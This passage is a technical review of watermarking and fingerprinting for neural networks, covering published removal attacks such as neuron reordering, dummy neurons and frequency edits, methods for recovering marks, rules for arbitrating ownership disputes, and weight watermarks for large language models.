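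The owner and the thief could also adjust their settings. The thief scores zero if an attack fails and otherwise scores the accuracy of the resulting network. Suppose the best attack leaves a network that is 93% accurate when the mark uses λ = 1, but only 90% accurate when it uses λ = 10. The owner chooses λ = 10, and the thief uses the attack that works best against it. *SoK* describes this outcome as a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. A scheme's loss under these rules therefore can't be blamed on a poor choice among the settings tried.

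No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove each mark while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the toughest trigger-set mark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. The five-point limit therefore had little influence on the result.

These are results for the three white-box schemes:

| Attack | Uchida | DeepMarks | DeepSigns |
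|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy penalty on large weights, then fine-tuning | Survived | Survived | Survived |
| Reordering neurons | Survived | Survived | Removed |
| Weight shifting | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Training a new network on the old one's answers | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Transfer learning | Removed | Removed | Removed |

Each result holds for both data sets. The heavy penalty probably failed because shrinking all the weights together makes every product smaller without changing its sign.

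In transfer learning, the thief takes a public network trained for another purpose and fine-tunes it on the stolen network's answers. This removed all eleven marks on CIFAR-10. No single attack removed every mark on ImageNet, but combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which trains the network on deliberately less certain answers, removed them all. A thief using this combination would not need to know which scheme the owner had chosen.

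### An attack on the average

In one study, weight shifting was the only weight modification that removed Uchida's mark. Ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting all failed, even though the marked layers were small. They had 432 weights on CIFAR-10 and 9,408 on ImageNet, compared with 36,864 in the smallest layer marked in Uchida's 2017 experiments.

The attack exploits the way the verifier reads each bit, as the sign of a weighted sum of the same filter averages, where the key sets the weights. Reversing the sign of every average would flip every bit, whatever the key. The thief doesn't need the key because the published method specifies which statistic holds the message.

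Reversing all the filters would ruin the network, but the averages across the filters are only a small part of what a layer contains. The rest describes how the filters differ from one another. An attack can disturb mainly the averages and leave most of those differences in place. Further training can then repair the network, but because that training doesn't optimize for the owner's message, it need not restore it.

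Spreading a bit over hundreds of averages protects it from changes in random directions, but not from a change aimed at all the averages together. A thief who flipped all 256 bits could still leave evidence, since getting every bit wrong is as unlikely by chance as getting every bit right, but an arbiter would have to agree in advance to count a reversed message as a match. A careful thief would instead try to flip only about half the bits.

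### Why a retrained copy escapes

Weight shifting might fail against a reader that used a different statistic. Retraining is a more basic problem for any mark in the weights.

If a marked network and an unmarked one give the same answers to every input a thief sends, a new network trained on those inputs and answers will end up with the same weights in both cases, as long as its random starting weights are also the same. The owner's key therefore reads the same bits from both copies. Since one copy came from a network that never held the message, about half the bits will match it.

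A new network trained on a marked network's answers should not recreate the owner's message. In practice, marked networks do answer slightly differently from unmarked ones, but those differences are not tied to the owner's key, and the new network starts from different random weights. The copy may also lack a layer of the right shape, and *SoK* notes that Uchida's key requires a layer of a particular shape. Yang and colleagues trained smaller networks on the answers of marked ones and scored all the weight marks as zero, reasoning that the parameters holding them no longer existed.

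Although trigger-set marks are in the network's answers, an ordinary one also disappeared completely in the same digit test. The thief queried the network with normal digits, which were unrelated to the secret images that had planted answers. Yang and colleagues concluded that a copy can inherit a mark only if the mark affects how the network handles ordinary inputs.

The *ingrain* method is meant to help a watermark survive distillation, in which a copy is trained on the original network's answers. The owner first trains a helper network on only the secret images and their planted labels, then trains the main network to give correct answers while also imitating the helper's answers on ordinary data. On handwritten digits, between 22% and 33% of the mark survived distillation, on a scale where guessing counts as zero, and accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.6 points. Some loss of accuracy is hard to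 avoid, because the mark has to change the network's answers to reach a copy trained on them.

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) introduces TwinMark, a watermark intended to pass to networks distilled from the marked one. A mark carried only in the weights should have no way to reach those networks.

### What removal costs

In *SoK*, training the ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 100 hours on one Tesla P100, a graphics processor from 2016, which would cost $43 at $0.43 an hour. Transfer learning took 23 hours, which would cost about $10. *SoK* concludes that the price of computing is unlikely to deter anyone.

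That conclusion doesn't apply to the largest models. Yao and colleagues cite a training cost of about $40 million for GPT-4. If transfer learning again took 23% of the computing, it would cost about $9 million. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds at that scale, but even a much smaller share would be too expensive for most thieves, though a large company or a state could afford it.

The 23 hours also exclude the time needed to train the starting network, a ResNet-101 that Google had published, and to collect suitable data. A thief who wants to copy a leading model needs a public model that is nearly as capable to start from, and has less reason to steal if one exists. On CIFAR-10, removing the mark took about 5,000 images with transfer learning and 20,000 with retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, both methods needed at least 500,000 of the 1.28 million training images, and copies trained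 only on pictures from another domain never became accurate enough to be useful.

Editing the stolen weights avoids most of the expense of retraining a model from the original's answers. On ImageNet, weight shifting needed only five passes through a third of the training data, equivalent to less than two full passes. White-box marks were also the quickest to remove there. As models grow, retraining from answers may become too expensive for most thieves long before editing does, so the owner of a very large model should worry most about attacks that start from the stolen file.

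### Marks and attacks in the frequency domain

*Rethinking Removal Attack and Fingerprinting Defense for Model Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presented an edit that needs no training. It uses the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG image compression. The transform rewrites a block of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth (low frequency) to rapidly alternating (high frequency). Applying it to a convolution filter gives a list of coefficients from which the original weights can be recovered exactly.

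An image classifier depends far more on the low-frequency coefficients of its weights than on the high-frequency ones. Setting the lowest-frequency third of the coefficients in an AlexNet to zero reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.33% to 19.31%, while setting the highest-frequency third to zero reduced it only to 88.01%. A thief can therefore replace the high-frequency coefficients and convert the result back into weights with almost no loss of accuracy.

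Replacing a third of the frequency coefficients in an AlexNet with Uchida's mark lowered accuracy from 83.09% to 82.21% and the recognition rate of the mark from 100% to 69.14%. A random key spreads each bit as evenly over the frequencies as over the weights, so the replacement should remove about a third of each bit's margin. Putting the same new value into every filter also adds an error that averaging over the filters cannot cancel.

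Whether the attack removed the mark depends on the threshold. If the recognition rate is the share of matching bits, 69.14% is 177 of 256, the same number as after overwriting the smallest layer in the 2017 test. An owner with a dated random key would still pass a threshold set for one false alarm in a million, but NeuralMark requires 227 matching bits. The attack did more harm to four fingerprinting methods, whose similarity scores fell to between 39% and 52%.

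Zhang and colleagues propose a new fingerprint as a defence, rather than a repaired watermark. The owner takes the low and middle frequencies of an early layer, combines them with a random matrix generated from the owner's identity, and registers the result with a trusted third party. The verifier measures how similar the suspect network's fingerprint is to the registered one.

The similarity stayed at 100% after the frequency attack because that attack does not alter the frequencies the fingerprint uses. It was above 97% after pruning and fine-tuning, while two independently trained networks scored only 6.27% and 2.51%. The researchers also altered coefficients at random, including the low-frequency ones. They had to change 40% of the coefficients to bring the similarity below 50%, and accuracy fell to 31.69%. A more determined thief might select which coefficients to change and then retrain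 the network. The fingerprint contains no message, so an owner cannot use it to tell one buyer's copy from another's.

Placing a watermark in certain frequency components of a filter can also protect it. In *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that fine-tuning leaves these components unchanged under ideal conditions. If every channel entering a convolution layer has the same value at every position in the picture, all nine weights that a 3 × 3 filter applies to one channel receive the same input, so they get the same gradient and move by the same amount. This changes their average but not the differences between them, so a message written in those differences stays intact.

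Real inputs vary across the image. If they vary only slowly, the proof shows that the chosen components change very little. The guarantee is weaker where the layer receives sharp edges or fine texture, and it applies only to changes caused by the task's gradient.

Fine-tuning barely changes the high-frequency components because smooth inputs hardly use them, but for the same reason a thief may be able to replace them without hurting the network. Tang and colleagues add a training term intended to make overwriting these components reduce the network's accuracy. An owner who uses such a mark should test it against deliberate edits to the high frequencies as well as further training.

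Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* that most robustness tests change the values of the weights but keep the network's layout fixed. In their own tests, they added dummy neurons that leave the network's outputs the same but stop the verifier from finding the right weights. After detecting and undoing those edits, they could again read every mark they tested.

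## Testing the mark against changes that leave the outputs the same

Fine-tuning, pruning and overwriting can reduce a network's accuracy, which limits how far a thief can take them. A function-preserving change alters the network's weights or layout but leaves every output the same, so a thief can apply it to all the layers at once, without training data and without knowing whether the network carries a mark. Such a change can completely alter the numbers that the owner reads with the key.

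### Changing a small network without changing its answers

A simple example is a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by an outgoing weight.

neuron A: incoming weights 0.4 and −0.2, outgoing weight 0.5
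neuron B: incoming weights −0.1 and 0.3, outgoing weight 1

For the input (2, 1), neuron A gives 0.6 and neuron B gives 0.1, so the output is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4. Suppose we use the key row (1, 1, 1, −1) to read one bit from the four incoming weights, in the order the file stores them.

| Change | Incoming weights in the file | Outgoing weights | Output | Product | Bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
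| None | 0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.5, 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Swap A and B | −0.1, 0.3, 0.4, −0.2 | 1, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Multiply A's incoming weights by 5, divide its outgoing weight by 5 | 2, −1, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.1, 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Add two neurons that cancel | The original four, then 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 1, 0.7, −0.7 | 0.4 | None | None |

The output stays the same for every input. Swapping two neurons changes only the order in which their contributions are added. Rescaling works because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number, here five, multiplies its output by the same number. The two added neurons have identical incoming weights, so their activations are always equal, and their contributions cancel because their outgoing weights are 0.7 and −0.7. The key row has four entries and the file now has eight weights, so the verifier can't multiply the row by the weights.

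A thief can also split a neuron. If neuron A has an outgoing weight of 0.5, it can be replaced by two copies with outgoing weights of 0.8 and −0.3 without changing the output, because the two weights add up to 0.5.

Many image networks allow one more change. They follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which turns a weighted sum *z* into

γ (*z* − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of *z* recorded during training, and γ and β are learned. If the thief reverses the signs of a filter's weights, μ and γ, the two reversals cancel and the result is the same as before.

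### What averaging over the filters cancels

Uchida's method averages a convolution layer's weights across its filters, so the order of those filters doesn't affect the mark. But the order of the layer's input channels still matters, and it depends on the order of the filters in the previous layer.

Suppose a layer has two filters, (3, 1) and (1, −3), with one weight for each of two input channels. Their average is (2, −1), and its product with the key row (1, −1) is 3, so the bit is 1. Swapping the two filters leaves the average at (2, −1). If the thief instead swaps two filters in the previous layer, this layer's input channels are swapped too. The filters become (1, 3) and (−3, 1), their average becomes (−1, 2), and the product becomes −3, so the bit changes to 0.

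In the layer that Uchida and colleagues used most, the 576 averages form 64 blocks of nine, one block for each input channel. Shuffling the previous layer's filters shuffles these blocks. A random shuffle leaves only about one block in place, so the key multiplies almost every average by the wrong number, and about half the extracted bits should be wrong.

*And Then There Were None* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, 2022) calls it a mistake to treat Uchida's mark as safe from reordering. When they shuffled the neurons of a marked wide residual network, 54.38% of the mark's bits were wrong. This seems to contradict *SoK*, in which reordering removed only the DeepSigns mark and Uchida's survived.

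Both measurements can be right, because they probably concern different layers. The layers marked in *SoK* had 432 weights (16 filters of 3 × 3 × 3) and 9,408 weights (64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3), which are the sizes of the first convolution layers in its two networks. A first layer's input channels are the red, green and blue of the picture, so there is no earlier layer for a thief to shuffle. An owner could avoid the reordering problem by marking the first layer, but those two layers have only 27 and 147 averages. The mark would also still be vulnerable to sign flips, which turn the average into a sum of filters with random signs.

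### Nine schemes, no loss of accuracy

Yan and colleagues combined reordering, rescaling and sign flips into one attack and applied it to every layer of networks marked with nine published schemes. The attack needs only a random order, a random positive multiplier and a random sign for each neuron, followed by a few matrix multiplications. The networks classified images, generated pictures and wrote captions, and all of them performed exactly as well afterwards as before. These are the shares of wrong bits for six of the schemes:

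| Scheme | Rescaling | Reordering | Sign flips | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 46.88% | 54.38% | 66.25% | 50.63% |
| RIGA | 44.18% | 33.66% | 52.03% | 49.78% |
| Greedy residuals | 2.73% | 47.66% | 51.95% | 52.34% |
| DeepSigns | 47.50% | 51.88% | 59.38% | 50.63% |
| Passports | 48.28% | 50.43% | 50% | 52.15% |
| Pruning pattern | 0% | 48.39% | 0% | 48.39% |

The last scheme encodes a QR code in the pattern of pruned and unpruned weights. Rescaling and sign flips can't change which weights are zero, so only reordering affects the code. Two of the three schemes missing from the table read each bit from the sign of a single number. Rescaling didn't affect them either, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

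The 66.25% for Uchida's method is 106 wrong bits out of 160, more than guessing would normally produce. This is perhaps because the random draw reversed more filters than it left alone, so the average still contained a faint copy of the message with every bit inverted.

Reordering the neurons left the network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 67.94%, but reduced its accuracy with the owner's secret passport from 67.89% to 0.30%. The scale factors computed from the passport follow the neurons' original order, so they were applied to the wrong neurons.

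A thief can choose the changes instead of drawing them at random. If a scheme reads its bits from the signs of scale factors, the thief can flip those signs to encode their own message without affecting the outputs. Yan and colleagues point out that this overwrites the watermark without any training.

### Neurons that do nothing

The second attack makes the layers larger. In the 2023 study that also reproduced the greedy-residual scheme, Yan and colleagues added dummy neurons, which have no effect on the network's outputs. The simplest kind has incoming or outgoing weights of zero, and a verifier can spot it easily. The other two kinds are groups of neurons whose contributions cancel out and neurons split into several copies, as in the small example. The thief can draw the weights for these two kinds from the same distribution as the real weights, then rescale the dummy neurons and shuffle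 them in among the real ones.

Adding dummy neurons usually makes the standard reading procedure stop with an error. If the thief adds three filters to the previous layer, the 576 averages become 603, but the key still has only 576 columns. Of the nine schemes, only greedy residuals could still produce a reading.

To test the others, the researchers let the verifier repair the layer by discarding the neurons with the smallest weights until it had the expected size. This didn't help, because the dummy neurons have weights of ordinary size, and the remaining neurons are out of order anyway. Adding fewer than 5% extra neurons defeated most of the schemes. The error rate reached 47.59% for DeepSigns when the researchers split neurons, and 57.57% for greedy residuals when they added groups of neurons that cancel out. Accuracy did not change, and the attack again needed no data. The QR-code scheme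 did better than the rest after the repair.

RIGA's error rate rose to 76.04%, which would be very unlikely by chance with a random key matrix, but RIGA uses a learned reader.

Removing the dummy neurons is easier than recovering the mark. In the first layer that contains them, all the neurons of one group have proportional incoming weights, because they receive the same inputs and must respond in the same way. A verifier can merge these neurons, add up their outgoing weights and delete any whose total is zero. The next layer then receives no input from dummy neurons, so the verifier can apply the same test there and continue layer by layer.

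Yan and colleagues removed every dummy neuron in this way, but all nine marks remained unreadable. On their error scale, a mark counts as lost at 50%, and Uchida's method scored 52.99%, which means about 46% of the bits were wrong. The thief had also rescaled the neurons, and a verifier who has only the suspect network can't know their original scale. A verifier who also has the original marked network could restore the neurons' scale and order and read the mark again.

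*DeepEclipse* (Pegoraro, Segna and colleagues, 2024) goes further by changing the number and shape of the layers. It replaces one layer with two that together do the same calculation, so that neither matches the layer the key was made for. This basic version targets a passive verifier, who follows the owner's instructions and stops if they fail. An active verifier may inspect the whole network and try to undo the changes, so a stronger version looks for layers with unusual frequency patterns in their weights and adds noise to them. The noise lowers accuracy by up to 4%, so this version no longer preserves the network's function. Noise can also destroy part of a mark, which reordering cannot do.

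### Putting the neurons back in order

An owner who still has the original network can look for each of its neurons in the suspect copy. *Find the Lady* (De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways to do this.

Ranking the neurons by the size of their weights failed because the sizes were too close together. In one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, the smallest gap was around 0.00001, so rounding the weights scrambled the ranking before it harmed the network. The researchers also designed a single input to which every neuron would respond differently, but after the network had trained for 1% longer, the responses identified only 10% of the neurons correctly. Using a separate input for each neuron worked, but storing them took more memory than the network itself. The researchers describe an earlier method from 2022, which recognises neurons by their responses to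 a learned set of inputs, as never fully successful.

The method that worked compares the weights directly, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* is the list of incoming weights for a neuron in the original, and *v* is the list for a neuron in the suspect copy. The similarity is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For each original neuron, the verifier finds the most similar neuron in the suspect layer, moves it to the original neuron's position and rearranges the next layer's input channels to match. The next layer's incoming weights are then in the right order for comparison, so the verifier can repeat the process there. This restores the order of the input channels, which Uchida's averaging does not protect from shuffling.

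Neurons are rarely mistaken for one another because their lists of weights are long. A filter in the VGG-16 layer has 2,304 weights, and two random lists of that length have a similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Even neurons that seem to do the same job are easy to tell apart by their weights. For example, two filters had almost perfectly correlated outputs, but the similarity of their weights was only −0.02.

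The restoration also has to work after the thief has altered the weights. De Sousa Trias and colleagues shuffled the second-to-last layer of nine networks and then applied other changes:

| Further change | Neurons returned to the right place |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for another 10% of the original training | 100% in all nine networks |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 100% in seven networks, 98% and 85% in the others |
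| Pruning 91% of the layer's weights | At least 98% in eight networks, 66% in the other |

The exception in the last row is YOLO-v5n, a small network that locates objects in pictures. Four-bit rounding made several of the networks useless, even though their neurons were still recognisable. After De Sousa Trias and colleagues restored the neurons' order, they could read Uchida's mark again, and it was as robust to the other changes as before.

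Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so a verifier can use it to match a neuron after rescaling but not to detect the rescaling. The researchers used this to build an altered network that no longer detected a pedestrian, although every neuron had a perfect similarity score. They recommend also comparing the lengths of the two weight vectors, which gives the multiplier so that the verifier can undo it. A filter with reversed signs would score −1, so a verifier who expects sign flips should look for the largest absolute similarity.

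A mark can also be designed not to depend on the order of the weights. Yan and colleagues suggest sorting the weights before computing the embedding loss, and some marks for language models use quantities that these symmetries leave unchanged. Tang and colleagues designed their frequency-based mark to withstand both rescaling and reordering. After randomly shuffling the filters of the marked layer in an AlexNet, they detected the mark every time on four data sets. But they shuffled only the layer's own filters, and Uchida's method already removes the effect of that order by averaging over the filters. A test that also shuffles the input channels would be more informative.

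### CANON and the traces of added neurons

Jiang and colleagues answered the dummy-neuron attack in 2026 with a recovery procedure called CANON. It relies on the fact that a neuron added by a thief has no effect only if its contribution cancels everywhere the network uses it. In modern networks, several later layers may use the same activations.

In a residual network, a thief who adds a dummy channel to a block's output must add a matching one to the input that the network sums with it. In networks where a layer passes its activations to many later layers, the dummy neurons must cancel out in each of them. These requirements leave a pattern that a verifier can look for without knowing how the thief built the dummies.

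1. Run a set of test inputs through the suspect network and record how strongly each channel responds.
2. Group the channels that are active on the same inputs and whose responses are proportional to one another.
3. For each group, add up the outgoing weights, adjusted for the differences in scale. If the total is close to zero in every layer that receives the group, delete it. Otherwise, merge it into a single channel.
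4. Rewrite all the later layers to fit the new set of channels, keeping both sides of each addition in the same order.

The researchers tested CANON on four image classifiers and the same nine schemes. They widened each layer by about 20% with dummy neurons, using several kinds together in the hardest tests, and also reordered and rescaled channels. After the attacks, between 38% and 63% of the watermark bits matched. Recovery returned every mark to its match rate from before the attack, which was 100% in most cases. It typically took about ten seconds, and in most cases less than a minute. On unattacked ResNet-18 networks that carried a mark, CANON left all 21 layers at their original size.

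The 100% figure depends on the original network, however. After removing the dummy neurons, the researchers compared the recovered weights with a clean copy, matched the channels one by one and then read the mark. They also report what the key reads without this comparison. The table shows the share of matching bits in a ResNet-18 after an attack that combined all the kinds of dummy neuron:

| Scheme | Before the attack | After the attack | CANON without the original | CANON with the original |
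|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 100% | 45.31% | 60.16% | 100% |
| Greedy residuals | 100% | 57.03% | 50.00% | 100% |
| DeepSigns | 100% | 48.44% | 50.00% | 100% |
| RIGA | 97.66% | 45.31% | 99.22% | 97.66% |

Without the original, eight of the nine schemes stayed between 33% and 61% across all four networks, which is close to guessing. Jiang and colleagues describe CANON as not requiring the original. This is true of the step that finds and removes the dummy neurons, but not necessarily of reading the mark, because the channels of the compact network left after that step may still be in the thief's order and at the thief's scale. Yan and colleagues met the same obstacle in 2023.

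RIGA is the exception. Its learned reader may be less sensitive to the order of the weights, or it may return the owner's message for layers that never held it, as in the pruning tests.

CANON has other limits. All the tests used MNIST, on the grounds that the procedure depends on a network's structure and hardly at all on its data. CANON rewrites only convolution and fully connected layers. It does not carry its changes through attention, which combines information from different parts of an input, or through layer normalisation, which rescales all the channels of a layer together. Transformers use both throughout, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform on language models. A thief could also fine-tune the network after adding the neurons, which would make the copies differ, so their responses would no longer be exactly proportional.

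### Erased or only misplaced

Whether these attacks erase a mark depends on whether the verifier has what is needed to reverse them. Yan and colleagues treat a mark as removed when the published procedure returns random bits, but De Sousa Trias and colleagues consider it still present because the right rearrangement brings it back.

Strictly function-preserving changes leave the owner's bits in the suspect network, but the information needed to find them is not there. Reordering, rescaling and sign flips are reversible, and adding neurons either leaves the original ones in the file or divides them into parts that add up to the original. An owner who kept the marked original has the information needed to find the bits, but if they kept only the key and the message, the mark is effectively erased for them.

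The owner therefore has to archive a complete copy of each marked network, including each buyer's version. This weakens one advantage of a weight watermark, that a small secret file is enough to check it. It also complicates the zero-knowledge proofs described earlier, which would have to cover restoring the network as well as reading the mark.

### What an arbiter may do before reading

If the arbiter could not alter a network before reading the mark, any thief could escape by shuffling the neurons, so the rules have to allow some repair. But an arbiter who may rearrange a network freely can find a message in almost any network. A layer with 64 input channels has about 2<sup>296</sup> possible orders. With a random key, each order has a 1 in 2<sup>256</sup> chance of reading as a given 256-bit message, so on average about a trillion orders of an unrelated layer would match it perfectly.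 A claimant has almost no chance of finding one of these by random search, but could expect to reach the usual threshold of 167 matching bits after trying about 1.6 million random orders.

The repair must therefore not use the key or the message. Comparing the suspect's weights with the owner's original meets this condition if the owner deposited that original before the dispute. The arbiter should choose the procedure in advance and apply it to the control networks too, because aligning a network with a marked one might shift the message read from it slightly towards the owner's.

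The arbiter can also check that the repair was legitimate by comparing the network's outputs before and after it. If the repair only reversed function-preserving changes, the outputs will be the same apart from tiny rounding differences. If they differ by more than that, the repair did more than reverse such changes, and the defendant could fairly object.

A successful repair is strong evidence even before anyone applies the key. If hundreds of filters in the suspect network each have a near-perfect partner in the owner's original, independent training is not a believable explanation. A defendant would also struggle to explain large groups of neurons that exactly cancel, because they have no engineering purpose. Simpler comparisons of two networks can miss the copying. When Yan and colleagues added groups of cancelling neurons, all four of the internal measures used by DeepJudge, a tool for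 detecting copied networks, exceeded its limits for a match.

Even a close match between two networks shows only that they are related, so the owner still needs the watermark and its dated commitment to help establish who copied whom.

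## Marking large language models

Most of the schemes described so far embed their bits through training, and researchers tested them on networks with millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. Even a short training run is expensive at that size, and a developer who wants a different message in each licensee's copy has to pay for one run per copy. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) noted in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* that recent schemes had reached only about 20 million parameters in image classifiers and 300 million in a language model. Their own scheme marks models of 7 to 70 billion parameters without training.

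Many developers also publish their models' weights, which users then routinely change. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, surveyed the literature and the popular models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and found four common changes: pruning, fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, usually eight or four instead of sixteen, and merging combines the weights of two related models into one. Users often fine-tune with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them.

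A mark in an openly released model has to survive all of these before anyone even tries to remove it.

### A message in the order of the parts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, in which several units called heads work in parallel, and a feed-forward block with thousands of neurons. As in an image classifier, reordering the heads or neurons doesn't change the output if the neighbouring matrices are reordered to match. Fernandez and colleagues use this reordering to embed a watermark, although a thief can also use it to scramble one.

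1. For each block, the owner draws 256 random orders and keeps the numbered list secret.
2. To write one byte (eight bits, so 256 possible values), the owner stores the block in the order with that number.
3. To read the byte, the owner puts the original block into each of the 256 orders and finds the one closest to the suspect block, measured by the sum of squared differences between the weights.

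With only four orders, a block can hold two bits. Suppose that three neurons have the weights 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3, that the owner writes the message 10, and that fine-tuning later changes the stored weights to 0.32, −0.12 and 0.37:

| Message | Original weights in this order | Squared distance from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4, −0.1, 0.3 | 0.0117 |
| 01 | −0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4517 |
| 10 | 0.3, −0.1, 0.4 | 0.0017 |
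| 11 | −0.1, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3537 |

The reading is still 10. In a real block the comparison covers millions of weights, so the right order stands out much more clearly.

The researchers write bytes in two other ways. Before each block, the model multiplies every channel by a learned factor, and the owner can change these factors and adjust the next matrix to compensate. The owner can also rotate the "query" and "key" vectors that an attention head multiplies together (this key is not the watermark's key). Rotating both by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.6, and so do (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vectors after a quarter turn.

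Fernandez and colleagues tested all three on LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter version has 32 layers. Two orders per layer give 64 bytes, two sets of scale factors another 64, and one set of rotations 32, for a total of 160 bytes, or 1,280 bits. The table shows the share of bytes read correctly after each change. To save time, the researchers normally compared only 100 rows of each matrix. The figures in brackets come from the full matrices, which take about 20 minutes to read.

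| What carries the message | Bytes | Added noise | 3-bit quantisation | Pruning 50% | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 64 | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Rotations | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale factors | 64 | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 160 | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Even the worst figure, about 33 matching bytes out of 64, is strong evidence, because an unrelated model would match only a quarter of a byte on average. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0, while weights in such models are typically a few hundredths, so noise that strong would almost certainly ruin the model before it hid the message. The fine-tuning result is less certain because it comes from a single marked model, while the others are averages over 100.

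In theory the changes leave a model's outputs the same, but computers round the weights to 16 bits, and the changes alter that rounding. When the marked and unmarked models each chose the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), their choices differed 0.2% of the time with one kind of change and 1.8% with all three. Writing the orderings into the 7-billion-parameter model took 3.5 seconds on two ordinary processors, and writing them into the 70-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds.

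The owner needs the original weights to read the message, and someone who knows the method can erase it without degrading the model by applying a new set of random orders, rotations and scale factors. Matching the parts to the original, which recovers Uchida's mark after a shuffle, doesn't recover this message because it was encoded in the order. As Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge, the owner could then still recognise the model as a copy but not tell whose copy it was.

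The method can also inconvenience honest buyers. If two copies have their parts in different orders, averaging their weights would produce a broken model, and a LoRA adapter trained for one copy wouldn't work on the other. The mismatch also makes careless collusion harder, although colluders could match up the parts first.

### Quantised copies and shuffled copies

Phones and laptops usually run quantised models, in which a four-bit weight can take only 16 values. A mark written after quantisation has to move weights by at least one step, so the owner must choose carefully which weights to change.

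*EmMark* (Zhang and Koushanfar, 2024) chooses which weights carry the owner's signature so that the model keeps its quality and the signature withstands attack. The owner later reads the signature from the weights and compares it with the original. Zhang and Koushanfar tested the scheme on quantised models from the OPT and LLaMA-2 families. They extracted every signature and reported resistance to both removal and forging.

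*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, the July 2025 paper from Lenovo Research, rates EmMark less favourably. Its comparison table lists EmMark as surviving fine-tuning and quantisation but not pruning, reordering, scaling or collusion. The researchers attacked only their own scheme, so the table reflects their judgement of EmMark rather than a test. They also say EmMark assumes that a thief has neither the original weights nor the secret that selects the watermark's positions. That is reasonable for a private model, but if the original is public, a thief can subtract it from the marked copy and see every changed weight.

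The Lenovo researchers designed their own mark to withstand reordering and scaling. Its carrier is the embedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. From the first layer's query and key matrices and a few chosen tokens, the owner computes a matrix *A*. Reversible changes inside the attention block leave it alone, because they cancel when the query and key matrices are multiplied together. (As printed, the formula for *A* gives one number per token where the later steps need a whole row, so anyone implementing the scheme has to work out the intended version.)

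The owner then picks 50 other rows of the embedding matrix and draws a secret rearrangement for each. In each row, the owner solves for new values of about ten entries, or about 500 in all, so that the rearranged row multiplied by *A* is close to zero. Llama3-8B averaged 65.58 on ten benchmarks with the mark and 65.56 without it.

To read the mark, the verifier first restores the order of the embedding's columns by comparing them with the original, so this scheme needs the original weights too. The verifier then multiplies each of the 50 rows by *A*, once with the secret rearrangement and many times with random ones. A row counts as a match if the result from the secret rearrangement is among the smallest 20%. Scaling the weights doesn't affect this ranking, because it multiplies all the results by the same factor.

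With an unrelated key, about 10 of the 50 rows match by chance, and a key needs at least 30 matches to pass. Each user has a separate key, so the owner identifies the leaker by finding which key passes, without decoding a message. The researchers calculate a 0.007% chance that at least one wrong key passes when there are 100,000 users.

They tested Gemma-2B, Phi3-4B and Llama3-8B, but not with random noise:

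| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Pruning 10% of the neurons | Nearly every mark detected |
| Pruning more than 30% | Detection falls, but so does accuracy, sharply |
| 8-bit quantisation | Every mark detected |
| 4-bit quantisation | Every mark detected, except 84% on Gemma-2B in the version for many users |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 to 100,000 examples | Between 32 and 50 of the 50 rows match |

The lowest fine-tuning result, 32 rows, is barely above the threshold. It came from Gemma-2B after the least fine-tuning, so the results seem to vary a good deal between runs.

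The scheme is easy to forge without a dated commitment. A random rearrangement has a one-in-five chance of being among the smallest 20% of results, so a claimant who can see the weights needs about five tries per row to make up a key that passes.

### Did this model generate the text?

The marks above can show whether a file is a copy of the owner's model, but teachers, publishers and platforms usually want to know whether a particular model generated a text. Services that run their own models can mark text as they produce it. At each step the model scores every possible next token, and the service slightly favours some tokens according to a secret rule. A detector later checks whether the text contains more favoured tokens than unmarked text would.

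Someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step, so the developer of an open model has to change the weights so that ordinary use produces marked text. The checker then needs the text and the developer's secrets, but not access to the computer that produced the text.

Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025), in *GaussMark*, do this by adding noise. The key ξ is a list of random numbers, one for each weight in a chosen part of the model, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. The developer adds it to the weights θ and releases the result:

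θ′ = θ + ξ

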